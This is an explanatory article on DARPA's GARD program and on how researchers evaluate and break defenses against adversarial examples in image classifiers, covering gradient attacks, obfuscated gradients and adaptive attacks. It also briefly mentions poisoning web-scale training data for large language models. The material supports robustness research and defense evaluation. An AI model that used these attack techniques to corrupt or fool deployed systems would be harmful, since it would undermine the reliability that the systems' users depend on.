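# Google Research in DARPA's GARD program: guidance on evaluating defenses and the self-study repository

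## What GARD was and what Google Research contributed

Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) was a research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the US military. DARPA announced the program in February 2019 and wound it down in 2024. GARD addressed a common weakness of machine-learning systems: a small, deliberate change to an input, often one that a person would not notice, can make the system give a wrong answer. DARPA paid universities and companies to build defenses against such changes and ways to test them. Google Research supplied training material, a self-study repository by Nicholas Carlini and Alexey Kurakin in which researchers practice attacking broken defenses.

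### Adversarial examples and the basic attacks

Take a classifier f, a function that turns an input x (a photograph, say, which to a computer is a long list of pixel values) into a label, and let y be the correct label. An adversarial example is a changed input x + δ that satisfies

f(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here δ is the perturbation, the change the attacker makes, and ε is the perturbation bound, the largest change allowed. The bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the perturbation. Image researchers most often measure it by the largest change to any single pixel value. With ε = 8/255, an attacker can change every pixel value by up to 8 steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale, and the result looks much like the original. Bruce Draper, who managed GARD for most of the program, described the effect to Federal News Network as "camouflage for machines".

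Attackers can alter a physical object instead of the digital image. The best-known case, which DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019) retold at the program's launch, is a stop sign with a few visual alterations that a self-driving car's software read as a 45 mph speed limit. A sticker changes a few pixels by a large amount, so a small ε does not describe it. Any claim that a model is safe therefore needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), the program's call for proposals, set out a range of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model and its defense, including every weight in the network. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and watch the outputs. A blind attacker cannot query the model, and has to build the attack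 on another model and hope it works on the target.

White-box knowledge makes the search for δ much easier, because it gives the attacker the model's gradients. Training a model means adjusting its weights to lower a loss L(x, y), a number that grows as the model's answer on x gets further from y. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input to raise the same number. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy published in 2014, does this in one step:

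x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓ L gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. FGSM keeps only the sign of the gradient and moves each value by ε in that direction. Each change is tiny, but their effects add up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the score moves by ε · m · n, so an attacker can change the score more at the same ε when the image has more pixels.

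Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller stride α:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)))

After each step, the projection Π moves any value more than ε from the original back to that limit. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Samy Bengio published an iterated attack of this kind in 2016. Aleksander Madry and colleagues added a random starting point the next year, and PGD became the field's standard test. PGD recalculates the slope at every step, so it finds adversarial examples that FGSM misses because its single step relies on the slope at x all the way to the edge of the permitted region.

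Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified inputs that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack. Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true figure, because an attack can fail even when an adversarial example exists. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 pictures correctly and PGD fools it on 40 of those. Its measured robust accuracy is 50%. If a better attack fools it on another 45, the figure drops to 5%, although the model has not changed.

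### What DARPA asked for in 2019

By 2019 researchers had proposed dozens of attacks and defenses, and the attackers were winning. In its call for proposals, DARPA described a field that had grown "increasingly pessimistic" about defense. Hava Siegelmann, GARD's first program manager, complained at the launch that developers had "rushed ahead" with little thought for the vulnerabilities of machine learning. Most defenses stopped the attack they were designed for but failed against the next one. DARPA considered adversarial training a partial exception. In this method, developers train a model on the adversarial examples that an attack such as PGD finds against it. DARPA noted that the method is meant to withstand any attack within a chosen bound on changes to the input, but that it is slow and doesn't stop attacks that measure those changes differently.

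The call divided the work into two technical areas, defenses and evaluation. The defense area had a theoretical half, on why models are vulnerable and what a defense can guarantee, and a practical half, which DARPA called the heart of the program. The evaluation area covered a testbed for trying the new defenses in realistic scenarios with images, audio and video. DARPA expected to make several awards for defenses and one for the testbed. The work was planned to last 48 months, in three phases that would progress from single sensors to combinations such as audio with video.

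An organization that won a defense award could hold no part of the evaluation award. A Government Evaluator, a role outside the call, would devise the scenarios and run the tests on the testbed. DARPA gave conflicts of interest as the reason for this separation, and the arithmetic of its scoring bears the worry out. Let N be a model's accuracy with no attack, P its accuracy under attack with no defense, B its accuracy under attack with an existing defense, and M its accuracy under attack with the new one. The two main measures were

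DFOM = (M − P) / (N − P) and DIBD = (M − P) / (B − P).

DFOM, the Defense Figure of Merit, is the share of the lost accuracy that a defense wins back. DIBD, the Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense, compares that gain with what the older method achieves. For images DARPA wanted scores above 0.3 and 1.3 in the first phase and above 0.7 and 2 in the second. Now take an invented case with N = 95, P = 5 and B = 45, and a new defense that keeps 50% accuracy under a strong attack. It scores 0.5 and about 1.1, and so misses one of the first-phase goals. If the tester happens to use a feebler attack on the new defense, and M comes out at 87, the scores rise to 0.91 and 2.05. The same defense has now passed the goals of the second phase. DARPA attached a warning about weak attacks to one of its lesser measures, but the two main ones are open to the same trick. (The final goals for sound and video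 asked for a DIBD above 100. Since M − P cannot exceed 100 points, a defense could reach that only where the older method recovered less than one point.)

Having separate teams build and test defenses removes the motive for using a weak attack, but it doesn't ensure that the testers have a strong one. The call limited GARD to published attacks, and inventing new ones was out of scope for the funded teams. The testbed's builders were to add attacks as other people published them, and adapt them to the scenarios where necessary. A defense based on a new idea would therefore mostly be tested against attacks designed with older ideas in mind, unless the tester knew how to rework an attack for that defense, which is the skill Google's material is meant to teach.

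### The toolkit of December 2021

On 21 December 2021 DARPA announced that the program's evaluation tools were open to everyone. DARPA (2021) wrote that there were few methods for testing defenses and that existing ones "lack rigor and sophistication". Researchers often believed that a defense worked across a range of attacks, then found that a minor variation broke it. DARPA credited the tools jointly to Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research, but did not explain what Chicago contributed.

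Armory, the testbed, came from Two Six Technologies, a contractor in Arlington, Virginia. According to Two Six Technologies' *armory-testbed*, the user writes a configuration file, and Armory runs the whole evaluation inside a software container so that another laboratory can repeat it under the same conditions. Attacks and defenses are interchangeable because Armory takes their common format from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a programming library that IBM built before GARD existed. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*, Draper said of ART that GARD had "made it better". Besides adversarial examples, ART covers poisoning (corrupting the training data), extraction (copying a model by way of its outputs) and inference (recovering facts about a model's training data).

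APRICOT (Adversarial Patches Rearranged In COnText) is a dataset for testing object detectors against physical patches, which are patterns that an attacker places in a scene to make the software miss or misidentify objects. MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, supplied datasets to the program. The last item in the set was Google's self-study repository, which contains what DARPA called "test dummies", common defense ideas that attackers have already broken.

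In the Open Source Initiative's 2023 podcast interview *How to secure AI systems*, Draper said that ART was for developers and Armory was for the separate groups that test a system before an organization accepts it. Draper thought tools were not enough because "you also need the intellectual background", which Google's tutorials were meant to provide.

The whole release was modeled on cryptography. Cryptographers publish their methods and let anyone attack them, and Draper argued in the 2021 announcement that this had improved the technology. He acknowledged in the podcast that the comparison has limits. Cryptographers can say how much security a longer key adds, but adversarial machine learning has no equivalent measure because its theory is less developed than its practice. Surviving open attack is therefore almost the only evidence that a defense works, and the strength of that evidence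 depends on how skilled the attackers were.

### Google's formal role, and the two authors

DARPA's public accounts do not settle Google's formal position in GARD. The 2021 announcement and the program page, DARPA's *GARD*, both count Google Research among the "GARD researchers". In the podcast, Draper mentioned the "folks at Google" and then called MITRE "another one of our partners", which implies that Google was a partner too. Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, said at a Washington think tank in March 2024 that new algorithms came from partnership with "the research teams that we're funding" and also with "researchers at Google" (transcript in CSIS's *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD*, 2024). That wording seems to place Google outside the funded teams.

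Two Six Technologies prints its DARPA contract number in Armory's documentation. Neither DARPA's announcements nor these interviews mention a contract, a grant or a place on the evaluation team for Google. The short history of GARD in Two Six's *armory-library* lists Two Six, IBM and MITRE as the industry participants and omits Google, though it is not presented as a full list. The most natural reading is that Google was an informal partner that DARPA did not pay, but such accounts could easily omit a subcontract under another organization's award.

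A later remark suggests that DARPA was loose about what it counted as GARD's work. In August 2024 The Washington Times (2024) reported a talk by Kathleen Fisher, the head of Turek's office, who credited GARD with discovering that $60 was enough to plant data on the internet that would corrupt large language models. Carlini was the first author of a 2023 paper on poisoning web-scale datasets that gives the same figure.

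Carlini came to Google after a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, and was already known for breaking other people's defenses. His talk slides *Recent Advances in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Carlini, 2019) give his affiliation as Google Research in the year GARD was launching. He stayed with the company until 2025, by then at Google DeepMind, and left for Anthropic. Kurakin, also at Google, had shown with Goodfellow and Bengio that adversarial examples can survive being printed and photographed. Carlini and Kurakin had worked together before the self-study course. Both contributed to the *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues), which documents an early open collection of attacks, and both co-wrote the 2019 guidance paper on evaluating defenses that underlies the self-study repository.

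### What became of the tools

DARPA programs have a fixed end, and Draper hoped that an international community of users would sustain GARD's tools, with IBM maintaining ART and Two Six maintaining Armory. Funding ended on schedule; the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). Turek said in the same article that DARPA had given some of the tools to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which promotes AI use across the Defense Department.

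Other documents confirm the transfer of Armory and ART. Two Six Technologies' *Armory open-source strategy* says that in 2023 the company started a version for the CDAO's testing project, the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), as a direct copy of GARD's Armory, and that the copy then diverged "radically" from the original. A slide in CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) lists both Armory and ART among tools for testing AI. IBM also prepared a selection of ART's methods for JATIC under the name HEART, and its *Introduction to HEART* describes ART as a library maintained by the Linux Foundation's AI and data arm. Neither Turek nor Two Six named Google's repository as part of what was transferred.

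The original Armory now opens with a deprecation notice, which says that the software is only for GARD's own research teams and that everyone else should use armory-library, the successor that grew out of the JATIC copy. Two Six archived the old repository in 2024 and stopped developing it. The successor specializes in evasion attacks, which use adversarial examples, and Two Six has left poisoning and model inversion for future releases. Draper's community has been slow to appear. A snapshot of armory-library's public record lists 35 contributors in total but only three in the most recent year. It also shows 61 downloads in a month, compared with 227 for the deprecated package in a separate snapshot.

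## How evaluations go wrong, and the 2019 guidance on doing them properly

Armory and ART can run an attack and report a robust accuracy, but the user still has to judge whether the attack was strong enough to make that number meaningful. Most of machine learning doesn't have this problem, because a classifier's accuracy on images it hasn't seen before is a fair estimate of how it will do on similar images. In the Google Research talk *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini showed how little the code changes for an adversarial test, in which an attack alters the images before the model classifies them.

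### A failed attack proves little

Anyone can check a successful attack by running the model on the altered image and measuring the alteration, but a failed attack may only have been too weak. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, called this an asymmetry, in that an attacker needs one method that works, while a defender has to show that no method can. Mistakes also tend to make the defense look better, because a bug or a badly chosen setting usually weakens the attack. Researchers who have just built a defense have little reason to look for a bug when they get the result they hoped for.

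Successful attacks need checking too, though the check is easier. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues had to correct an earlier version of *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) because a bug had let the attack make changes ten times larger than the defense's bound. Stanislav Fort, one of the defense's inventors, found the mistake. The corrected attack saves its images to disk, and a separate script tests them against the original defense.

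### Obfuscated gradients

PGD and similar attacks raise the loss by following its gradient. A defense can stop them by making the gradient unhelpful without removing the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues named this effect obfuscated gradients and found three ways it arises.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because the defense contains a step that has no useful slope. Suppose a defense rounds every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the nearest tenth. Moving a pixel from 0.42 to 0.43 has no effect, since both round to 0.4, so the gradient is zero and PGD leaves the pixel unchanged. Yet moving it from 0.44 to 0.46 changes the classifier's input from 0.4 to 0.5, five times the attacker's change.

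The remedy is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Software computes a gradient in two passes: a forward pass from the input to the loss, and a backward pass that multiplies the slopes of the steps in reverse order. Call the rounding step g. BPDA runs the real g on the forward pass, and on the backward pass replaces it with a smooth function that behaves similarly. Since g(x) is close to x, the simplest substitute is x itself, which has a slope of 1:

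∇ₓ L(g(x), y) ≈ ∇_z L(z, y), evaluated at z = g(x).

Each step then points in a slightly wrong direction, so the attack needs more steps, but it still arrives at an adversarial example. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute for the forward pass as well as the backward pass, the attack became much weaker or failed.

Thermometer encoding shows how much this can change a published result. Its inventors, among them Goodfellow, replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the defense kept 50% accuracy under their own attack at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255), or 80% when they added adversarial training. BPDA cut those figures to 0% and 30%. Adversarial training alone keeps about 50% at the same bound, so adding the encoding made the model less robust.

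Stochastic gradients come from defenses that make random choices, such as resizing each image by a random amount. The gradient for one random draw is a poor guide to the next, so an attacker can average the gradient over many draws, a method called Expectation over Transformation. Against a defense that randomly switches off neurons, averaging over ten draws per step was enough to reduce accuracy to 0% at ε = 0.031. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a random-resizing defense from 32.8% to zero with an attack over a larger set of random choices, which the defense's inventors had dismissed as "computationally impossible".

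Vanishing and exploding gradients occur in defenses that run an image through a long loop of computation, for instance to clean it up before classifying it. The backward pass multiplies together one slope for each stage of the loop. A hundred slopes of 0.5 multiply to almost nothing, and a hundred of 1.5 to about 4 × 10¹⁷. The attacker can avoid the loop by searching only among images that the loop would leave unchanged. BPDA also works sometimes, and it cut the accuracy of PixelDefend, a defense of this kind, from a claimed 46% to 9%.

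Athalye and colleagues tried these methods on defenses from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the field's main venues. Of the 13 defense papers, they examined the nine that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks broke six of those completely, cutting accuracy to 9% or less when the defenses were tested without added adversarial training, and reduced the seventh to 55%. The two defenses that withstood the attacks were both forms of adversarial training, and the better known, by Madry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy. Carelessness doesn't explain the failures, since most of these papers devoted about half their space to evaluation, by the attackers' estimate, and all had passed peer review.

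### The 2019 paper

Carlini turned the lessons of that study into a web page of advice, *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* (Carlini, 2018). In it, he compared a defense that stops only known attacks to a cipher that shifts each letter by 14 places because someone has broken the one that shifts by 13. Within a year, he and eight coauthors, including Athalye, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Madry, expanded the page into a paper, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019). They published it in February 2019, the same month DARPA announced GARD. They thanked three colleagues in the acknowledgments and named no funder.

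The 2019 guidance gives three reasons for studying robustness. The first is security, though it expresses doubt about the field's favorite example, since few people stand to gain financially from making a self-driving car misread a sign. The second is to find a system's worst case. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have about a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker who searches for it may well find it. The third is scientific. A classifier can beat people on ordinary images and still fail on changes that would hardly trouble a person, so robustness measures a kind of progress that accuracy does not.

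An evaluation needs a threat model, whatever the reason for doing it. The attacker may aim for any wrong answer or a particular one, and the limit on changes to the input is usually a norm and an ε. Without such limits, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivial to refute by replacing the image. Carlini and colleagues conceded that small pixel changes don't represent real attacks well, but thought that a model that can't withstand them almost certainly can't withstand anything more realistic.

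The 2019 guidance follows cryptography in assuming that the attacker knows how the defense works. The defender may keep a small secret, like a cryptographic key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system. A fixed random vector added to the model's outputs fails the second condition, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. Fresh random numbers for each input satisfy it. The threat model should not limit the attacker's computing time, since hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000. Adversarial examples outside the threat model's stated bound may be interesting, but they don't break the defense.

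The most important requirement is an adaptive attack, reworked for the particular defense, rather than a standard attack with default settings. Much of the checklist that follows is meant to ensure that this attack works. Researchers should double the number of steps and see whether the attack improves, which would mean that it had stopped too soon. They should confirm that the attack succeeds when the defense's random choices are fixed, and try it on a version of the model without the defense. They should also release their code and trained models. Athalye and colleagues had spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR defenses as attacking them.

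### Why the sanity tests work

Some of the checks require no knowledge of the defense. Robust accuracy has to obey certain relations, and if the measured figures violate one of them, something is wrong with the attack.

- Iterated attacks should beat one-step attacks. PGD with a single step of size ε makes the same move as FGSM, so a properly configured PGD can do at least as well. If it does worse, it has probably got stuck at a local peak of the loss, or its steps are the wrong size.
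- A larger ε should never help the defender. Every change allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so an attacker with the larger budget can always reuse the smaller attack.
- An unbounded attack should bring accuracy to 0%. With no limit on the changes, the attacker can turn a picture of a dog into a picture of a truck. Even at ε = 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, the attacker can make every image the same solid gray, and no classifier can then do better than guessing.
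- White-box attacks should beat black-box attacks. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, including ignore the gradient. If an attack without gradients does better, the gradients are probably misleading.

The thermometer-encoding paper's own results had failed the last of these tests. Adversarial examples made on a different model cut accuracy to 67%, but the paper's white-box attack only cut it to 80%. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of machine learning in vote counting, found a similar fault using the unbounded test. One iterated attack left a model 16% accurate even with no effective limit on the changes, so the researchers concluded that the gradients were unreliable and worked on a better attack.

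Sabre, a defense accepted at a leading security conference for 2024, supposedly kept about 93% accuracy at ε = 0.5. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, traced the error to a misuse of BPDA. The evaluators had applied it to a step that already had a useful gradient, and removing BPDA reduced accuracy to 0%.

### Combining several attacks

Researchers usually run more than one attack, and the 2019 paper has a rule for adding up the results. For each image, take the worst outcome over all the attacks, and only then average over the images:

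robust accuracy = meanₓ minₐ c(a, x)

Here c(a, x) is 1 if the model still classifies image x correctly after attack a, and 0 if it doesn't. The common mistake is to average c over the images separately for each attack and report the lowest average.

Suppose a model correctly classifies 100 images before any attack. Attack A fools it on images 1 to 40, and attack B fools it on images 31 to 70. Each attack leaves 60% accuracy, so a paper that reports them separately will give 60% as the result. But an attacker can choose whichever attack works on each image, and the two attacks together succeed on images 1 to 70, so the model's measured robust accuracy is 30%. With other overlaps, the same two scores could give a combined accuracy anywhere from 20% to 60%, so the separate scores aren't enough to calculate it.

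Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that the difference is often small in practice. When Zhang and colleagues combined two strong attacks that separately left 11.3% and 13.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 10.9%. The rule matters more when the attacks differ in kind. It also stops authors from claiming that one defense is better against attack A and another against attack B, a comparison that means little if one of the attacks is weak.

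### What the checklist can't do, and a partial answer

Carlini and colleagues warned readers not to follow their list mechanically. They called its items "neither necessary nor sufficient", and expected that some completely ineffective defenses would satisfy every one. Adversarial training, among the strongest defenses known at the time, did not satisfy them all.

The sanity tests compare attacks with one another, so they can't reveal a weakness that all the attacks share. For example, a defense might keep 70% accuracy under FGSM, 65% under a black-box attack and 60% under PGD, with accuracy falling steadily to zero as ε grows. Those figures are in the right order, but an adaptive attack that nobody has thought of might still cut accuracy to 5%. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that even papers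 that tried to follow the guidelines could get their evaluations wrong. They blamed the need to tune attacks by hand for each defense, and proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, as a minimum test. It lowered robust accuracy by over ten percentage points on 13 of more than 50 published models.

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, took another approach. They compared a claim of robustness to a theorem, and its evaluation to the proof. A mathematician can reject a proof by pointing to a bad step, without having to prove the opposite, but critics of a defense had generally had to break it. Carlini, a coauthor, had already recommended in 2019 that researchers try any new attack on a deliberately broken model. Zimmermann and colleagues made such a model out of the defense itself, with what they call an active test:

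1. Take a test image and sample many slightly altered copies from inside the permitted region, plus at least one from its edge.
2. Keep the whole defended network except its last layer, and train a new last layer to put the inner copies in one class and the edge copy in another.
3. Check that the new layer separates them perfectly, and skip the image if it doesn't. The edge copy is now an adversarial example that certainly exists within ε.
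4. Run the original attack on the modified network. An attack that can't find an adversarial example here gives little reason to trust its failure on the real defense.

They repeated this over 512 images and required an attack to succeed on at least 95% of those tested. They also ran a random search on the same network to check whether the task was too easy. For defenses that try to detect adversarial examples, they added a second version of the test in which the attack has to trigger the detector, because an attack that ignores the detector might pass the ordinary version.

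They applied the test to thirteen published defenses, a set that partly overlaps with the thirteen re-evaluated in 2020. Eleven of the original evaluations failed it, including those of two defenses that nobody had yet broken. For one of the two, the original attack found the planted example only 4% of the time, because the evaluators had let part of the network keep changing while the attack ran. Fixing that and running more steps of PGD lowered robust accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%. The other defense was a detector that the original attack had ignored, and a new attack on both the classifier and the detector lowered robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

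The two evaluations that passed were also flawed. In one, a working attack was given the model's predicted label instead of the correct one, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The active test can't catch this, because the modified network classifies every image correctly before the attack. In the other, the planted examples were too easy, and random search found them more than 75% of the time. Since all thirteen evaluations were bad, the study is better evidence that the test catches bad evaluations than that it passes good ones. Four of the stronger attacks that broke their defenses also failed the test, so an attack can score low and still be useful.

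The test also needs adapting for networks with an unusual last layer, which may be impossible for some designs. Where it applies, it can give an early warning. Zhang and colleagues ran it on the original evaluation of the 2024 defense whose bound their first attack had exceeded, and got a pass rate of just 60%. Their corrected attack then reduced the defense's robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10, and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes.

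## Adaptive attacks, and whether the guidance changed practice

An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defense, with full knowledge of how that defense works. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) argues informally that no standard set of attacks can be enough to evaluate every defense, because for any attack, someone can build a defense that stops it and still isn't robust.

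Rounding an undefended network's output scores very finely hardly ever changes its labels, so the old adversarial examples still work, but the gradient is now zero and PGD can't move. An attacker who knows about the rounding leaves it out when computing the gradient. Adding attacks to the standard set only helps until somebody builds a defense that stops those too, on purpose or by accident. Many researchers had also reused an attack adapted to an earlier defense without reworking it for their own, which made it just another standard attack.

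### Thirteen defenses from leading conferences

Tramèr and colleagues estimate that almost no defense papers used adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. To test whether the newer defenses were robust, they chose thirteen from papers accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS. Each defense had to illustrate a clear idea, and where two seemed likely to fail in the same way, they kept only one. They reported results for every defense chosen. Ten of the thirteen papers had already tried an adaptive attack.

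All thirteen defenses were weaker than their inventors had claimed, and none of the attacks required a new technique. Twelve of the thirteen teams replied and confirmed the results. Google supported Carlini's work on the paper, and the four authors also acknowledged a DARPA contract without naming the program.

Seven of the defenses allow a direct comparison of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The earlier figures come from the original papers or from attacks similar to those in the papers.

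| Defense | ε | Earlier figure | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | 8/255 | 13.1% | 0% |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy | 0.031 | 24% | under 0.5% |
| Error Correcting Codes | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble Diversity | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup Inference | 8/255 | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net | 8/255 | 35% | 15% |
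| ME-Net with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical Adversarial Training, classifier plus detectors | 8/255 | 30% | 11% |
| Asymmetrical Adversarial Training, detectors only | 8/255 | 55% | 37% |

Under attack, the model with Mixup Inference kept 43.9% accuracy, compared with 42.5% without the defense. The paper on EMPIR, which takes a majority vote of three networks, had reported 13.5% accuracy at ε = 0.1, and the new attack left 1.5% at less than a third of that bound. The paper on a defense against attackers who alter only a few pixels reported over 75% accuracy with 55 pixels changed. The new attack needed a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as for an undefended model. A detector for doctored speech recordings raised the median change an attacker needed from 41 to 46, on a scale of 65,536. The remaining three defenses, a generative classifier and two detectors,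 failed on essentially every CIFAR-10 image.

### What the successful attacks had in common

Tramèr and colleagues wanted to teach the method, so they described their false starts as well as the attacks that worked. Their main advice was to start with plain gradient descent on a suitable loss and add something only when that fails, because it is much easier to find out why a simple attack isn't working. *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* had tested its detector with an attack that summed four losses, which gradient descent was unlikely to satisfy all at once. Tramèr and colleagues instead made a confidently misclassified image, then searched along the line between it and the original for a point that passed both of the detector's checks. Their attack cut accuracy to 0% with no detections.

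An attack should also cover the whole defense, including any step that processes the image first. The few-pixel defense had been tested only on adversarial examples made for the classifier alone. Every step of its processing had a usable gradient, so including the processing in the attack was enough to defeat it. A complicated defense, though, may depend mostly on one part. The generative classifier combines three networks and adds up four terms to score each class, but only one term varied much between classes, and attacking that term alone brought accuracy below 5%.

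Much of the skill in an adaptive attack is in choosing the loss. It should be consistent, meaning that a higher loss always makes a stronger attack. Asymmetrical Adversarial Training has a detector for each class, and one version accepts an image only if the predicted class's detector accepts it. Its inventors' attack fooled the classifier and then raised the highest score among the detectors for wrong classes. This could produce an image that the classifier labeled a ship but only the truck detector accepted, which the defense would reject. The new attack picks one wrong class, pushes both the classifier and that class's detector toward it, and repeats this for every other wrong class.

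An attack's settings matter even when its loss is good. The Ensemble Diversity paper had run PGD for ten steps. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%, running 250 steps lowered it to 10%, and trying three times per image lowered it to 7%. A different kind of attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and works back toward the original, succeeded on the remaining images.

Using a weak attack for adversarial training also weakens the defense, because the model learns to resist only that attack. ME-Net with adversarial training kept 32% accuracy under attack, while adversarial training alone keeps over 40% on the same kind of network.

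This guidance is not a set of rules. Tramèr and colleagues first attacked EMPIR by averaging its three networks' probabilities, although the defense counts the networks' votes. They knew this made the loss inconsistent, but they tried it first because it was simple, and it worked.

### k-Winners-Take-All

Most defenses with obfuscated gradients have them by accident, but k-Winners-Take-All was designed to destroy the gradient. In each layer of the network, the defense keeps the k largest outputs and sets the others to zero. With k = 2, the outputs (5, 3, 2.9, 1) become (5, 3, 0, 0). If a tiny change to the image raises 2.9 to 3.1, the result is (5, 0, 3.1, 0), and the next layer receives a quite different input. The tested version kept one output in ten.

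The original paper reported 13.1% accuracy at ε = 8/255, or 50.0% with adversarial training. Its evaluation used PGD with 20 to 40 steps, and adversarial examples made on a separately trained copy of the network, which the paper called the strongest black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that this attack was the strongest, because two networks with the same design can differ greatly internally, and examples transferred between them often fail.

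They first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. A plot of the loss near an unmodified image showed that it was roughly flat over a very short distance, then jumped to another level and stayed flat again. The gradient at any point therefore describes only the small plateau around it, not which way the loss rises over the whole permitted region.

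They hypothesized that averaging the slope over a wider area would give the attack a useful direction. At each step, the attack estimated the overall slope from 20,000 random perturbations with a standard deviation of 8/255. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% for the plain model and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. Like thermometer encoding two years earlier, the defense had made adversarial training less effective.

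### The Odds are Odd

This defense is a detector, and its published evaluation had no obvious warning signs. It relies on the idea that random noise disturbs adversarial examples more than ordinary images. A classifier gives every class a score z and picks the highest. Let y be the class it picks and i any other class. The detector measures how much of y's lead the noise destroys:

D = [z_y(x) − z_i(x)] − average over noise η of [z_y(x + η) − z_i(x + η)]

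The defense rejects the image if D exceeds a threshold for any i. Its inventors reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

Some invented numbers show why the standard attacks failed. Suppose the threshold is 5, and noise reduces an ordinary photograph's lead from 10 to 8, so D is 2. PGD pushes the loss as high as it can, which produces very confident mistakes. Noise might reduce a lead of 40 to 15, so D is 25, well above the threshold. Other attacks look for the smallest change that works and stop as soon as the label flips. The lead is then perhaps 1, and noise turns it into −6, so D is 7, which is also above the threshold. The inventors had also averaged PGD over the noise (Expectation over Transformation). That makes the mistake more robust to noise, but the lead before noise is added can still be far too large.

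Tramèr and colleagues concluded that an adversarial example would pass if its confidence and its resistance to noise were both ordinary. So they took an ordinary image x_t from another class and used PGD to copy its scores, by minimizing

‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖²

where x′ is the altered image. This fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the results, or 10% when it used ten kinds of noise. They then averaged the same objective over the noise, so that the noisy copies would match as well. Detection fell to 0%, below the rate at which the detector rejects ordinary images by mistake. The inventors had used the right tool for randomness with the wrong objective.

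The attack may work only if the classifier is easy to manipulate. Earlier work had found it hard to copy another image's scores in an adversarially trained network, and Tramèr and colleagues left that case as an exercise for the reader.

### The case for standard attacks

Each of these attacks took expert time, and a field that produces hundreds of defenses a year can't give that much to every one. AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks by Croce and Hein, runs without tuning. Two are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls. One of those uses a loss that stays the same when all of a model's scores are multiplied by a constant, because very large scores can make the usual gradient vanish. The third attack searches for the smallest change that causes a mistake, and the fourth, Square Attack, searches at random without gradients. Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on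 49 models that make no random choices. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported for all but one model, where it was 0.03 percentage points higher. For eight models, it was more than 30 points lower.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues used AutoAttack to build *RobustBench*, a public ranking that had over 120 entries by 2021. An earlier site had relied on volunteers to send in attacks, and too few did. RobustBench excludes models whose gradients are generally zero, models that make random choices, and models that run an optimization loop on each input, because no standard test worked reliably on them. The rules exclude ME-Net and Mixup Inference, for example, because both make random choices. The top entries were all forms of adversarial training, which AutoAttack handles well.

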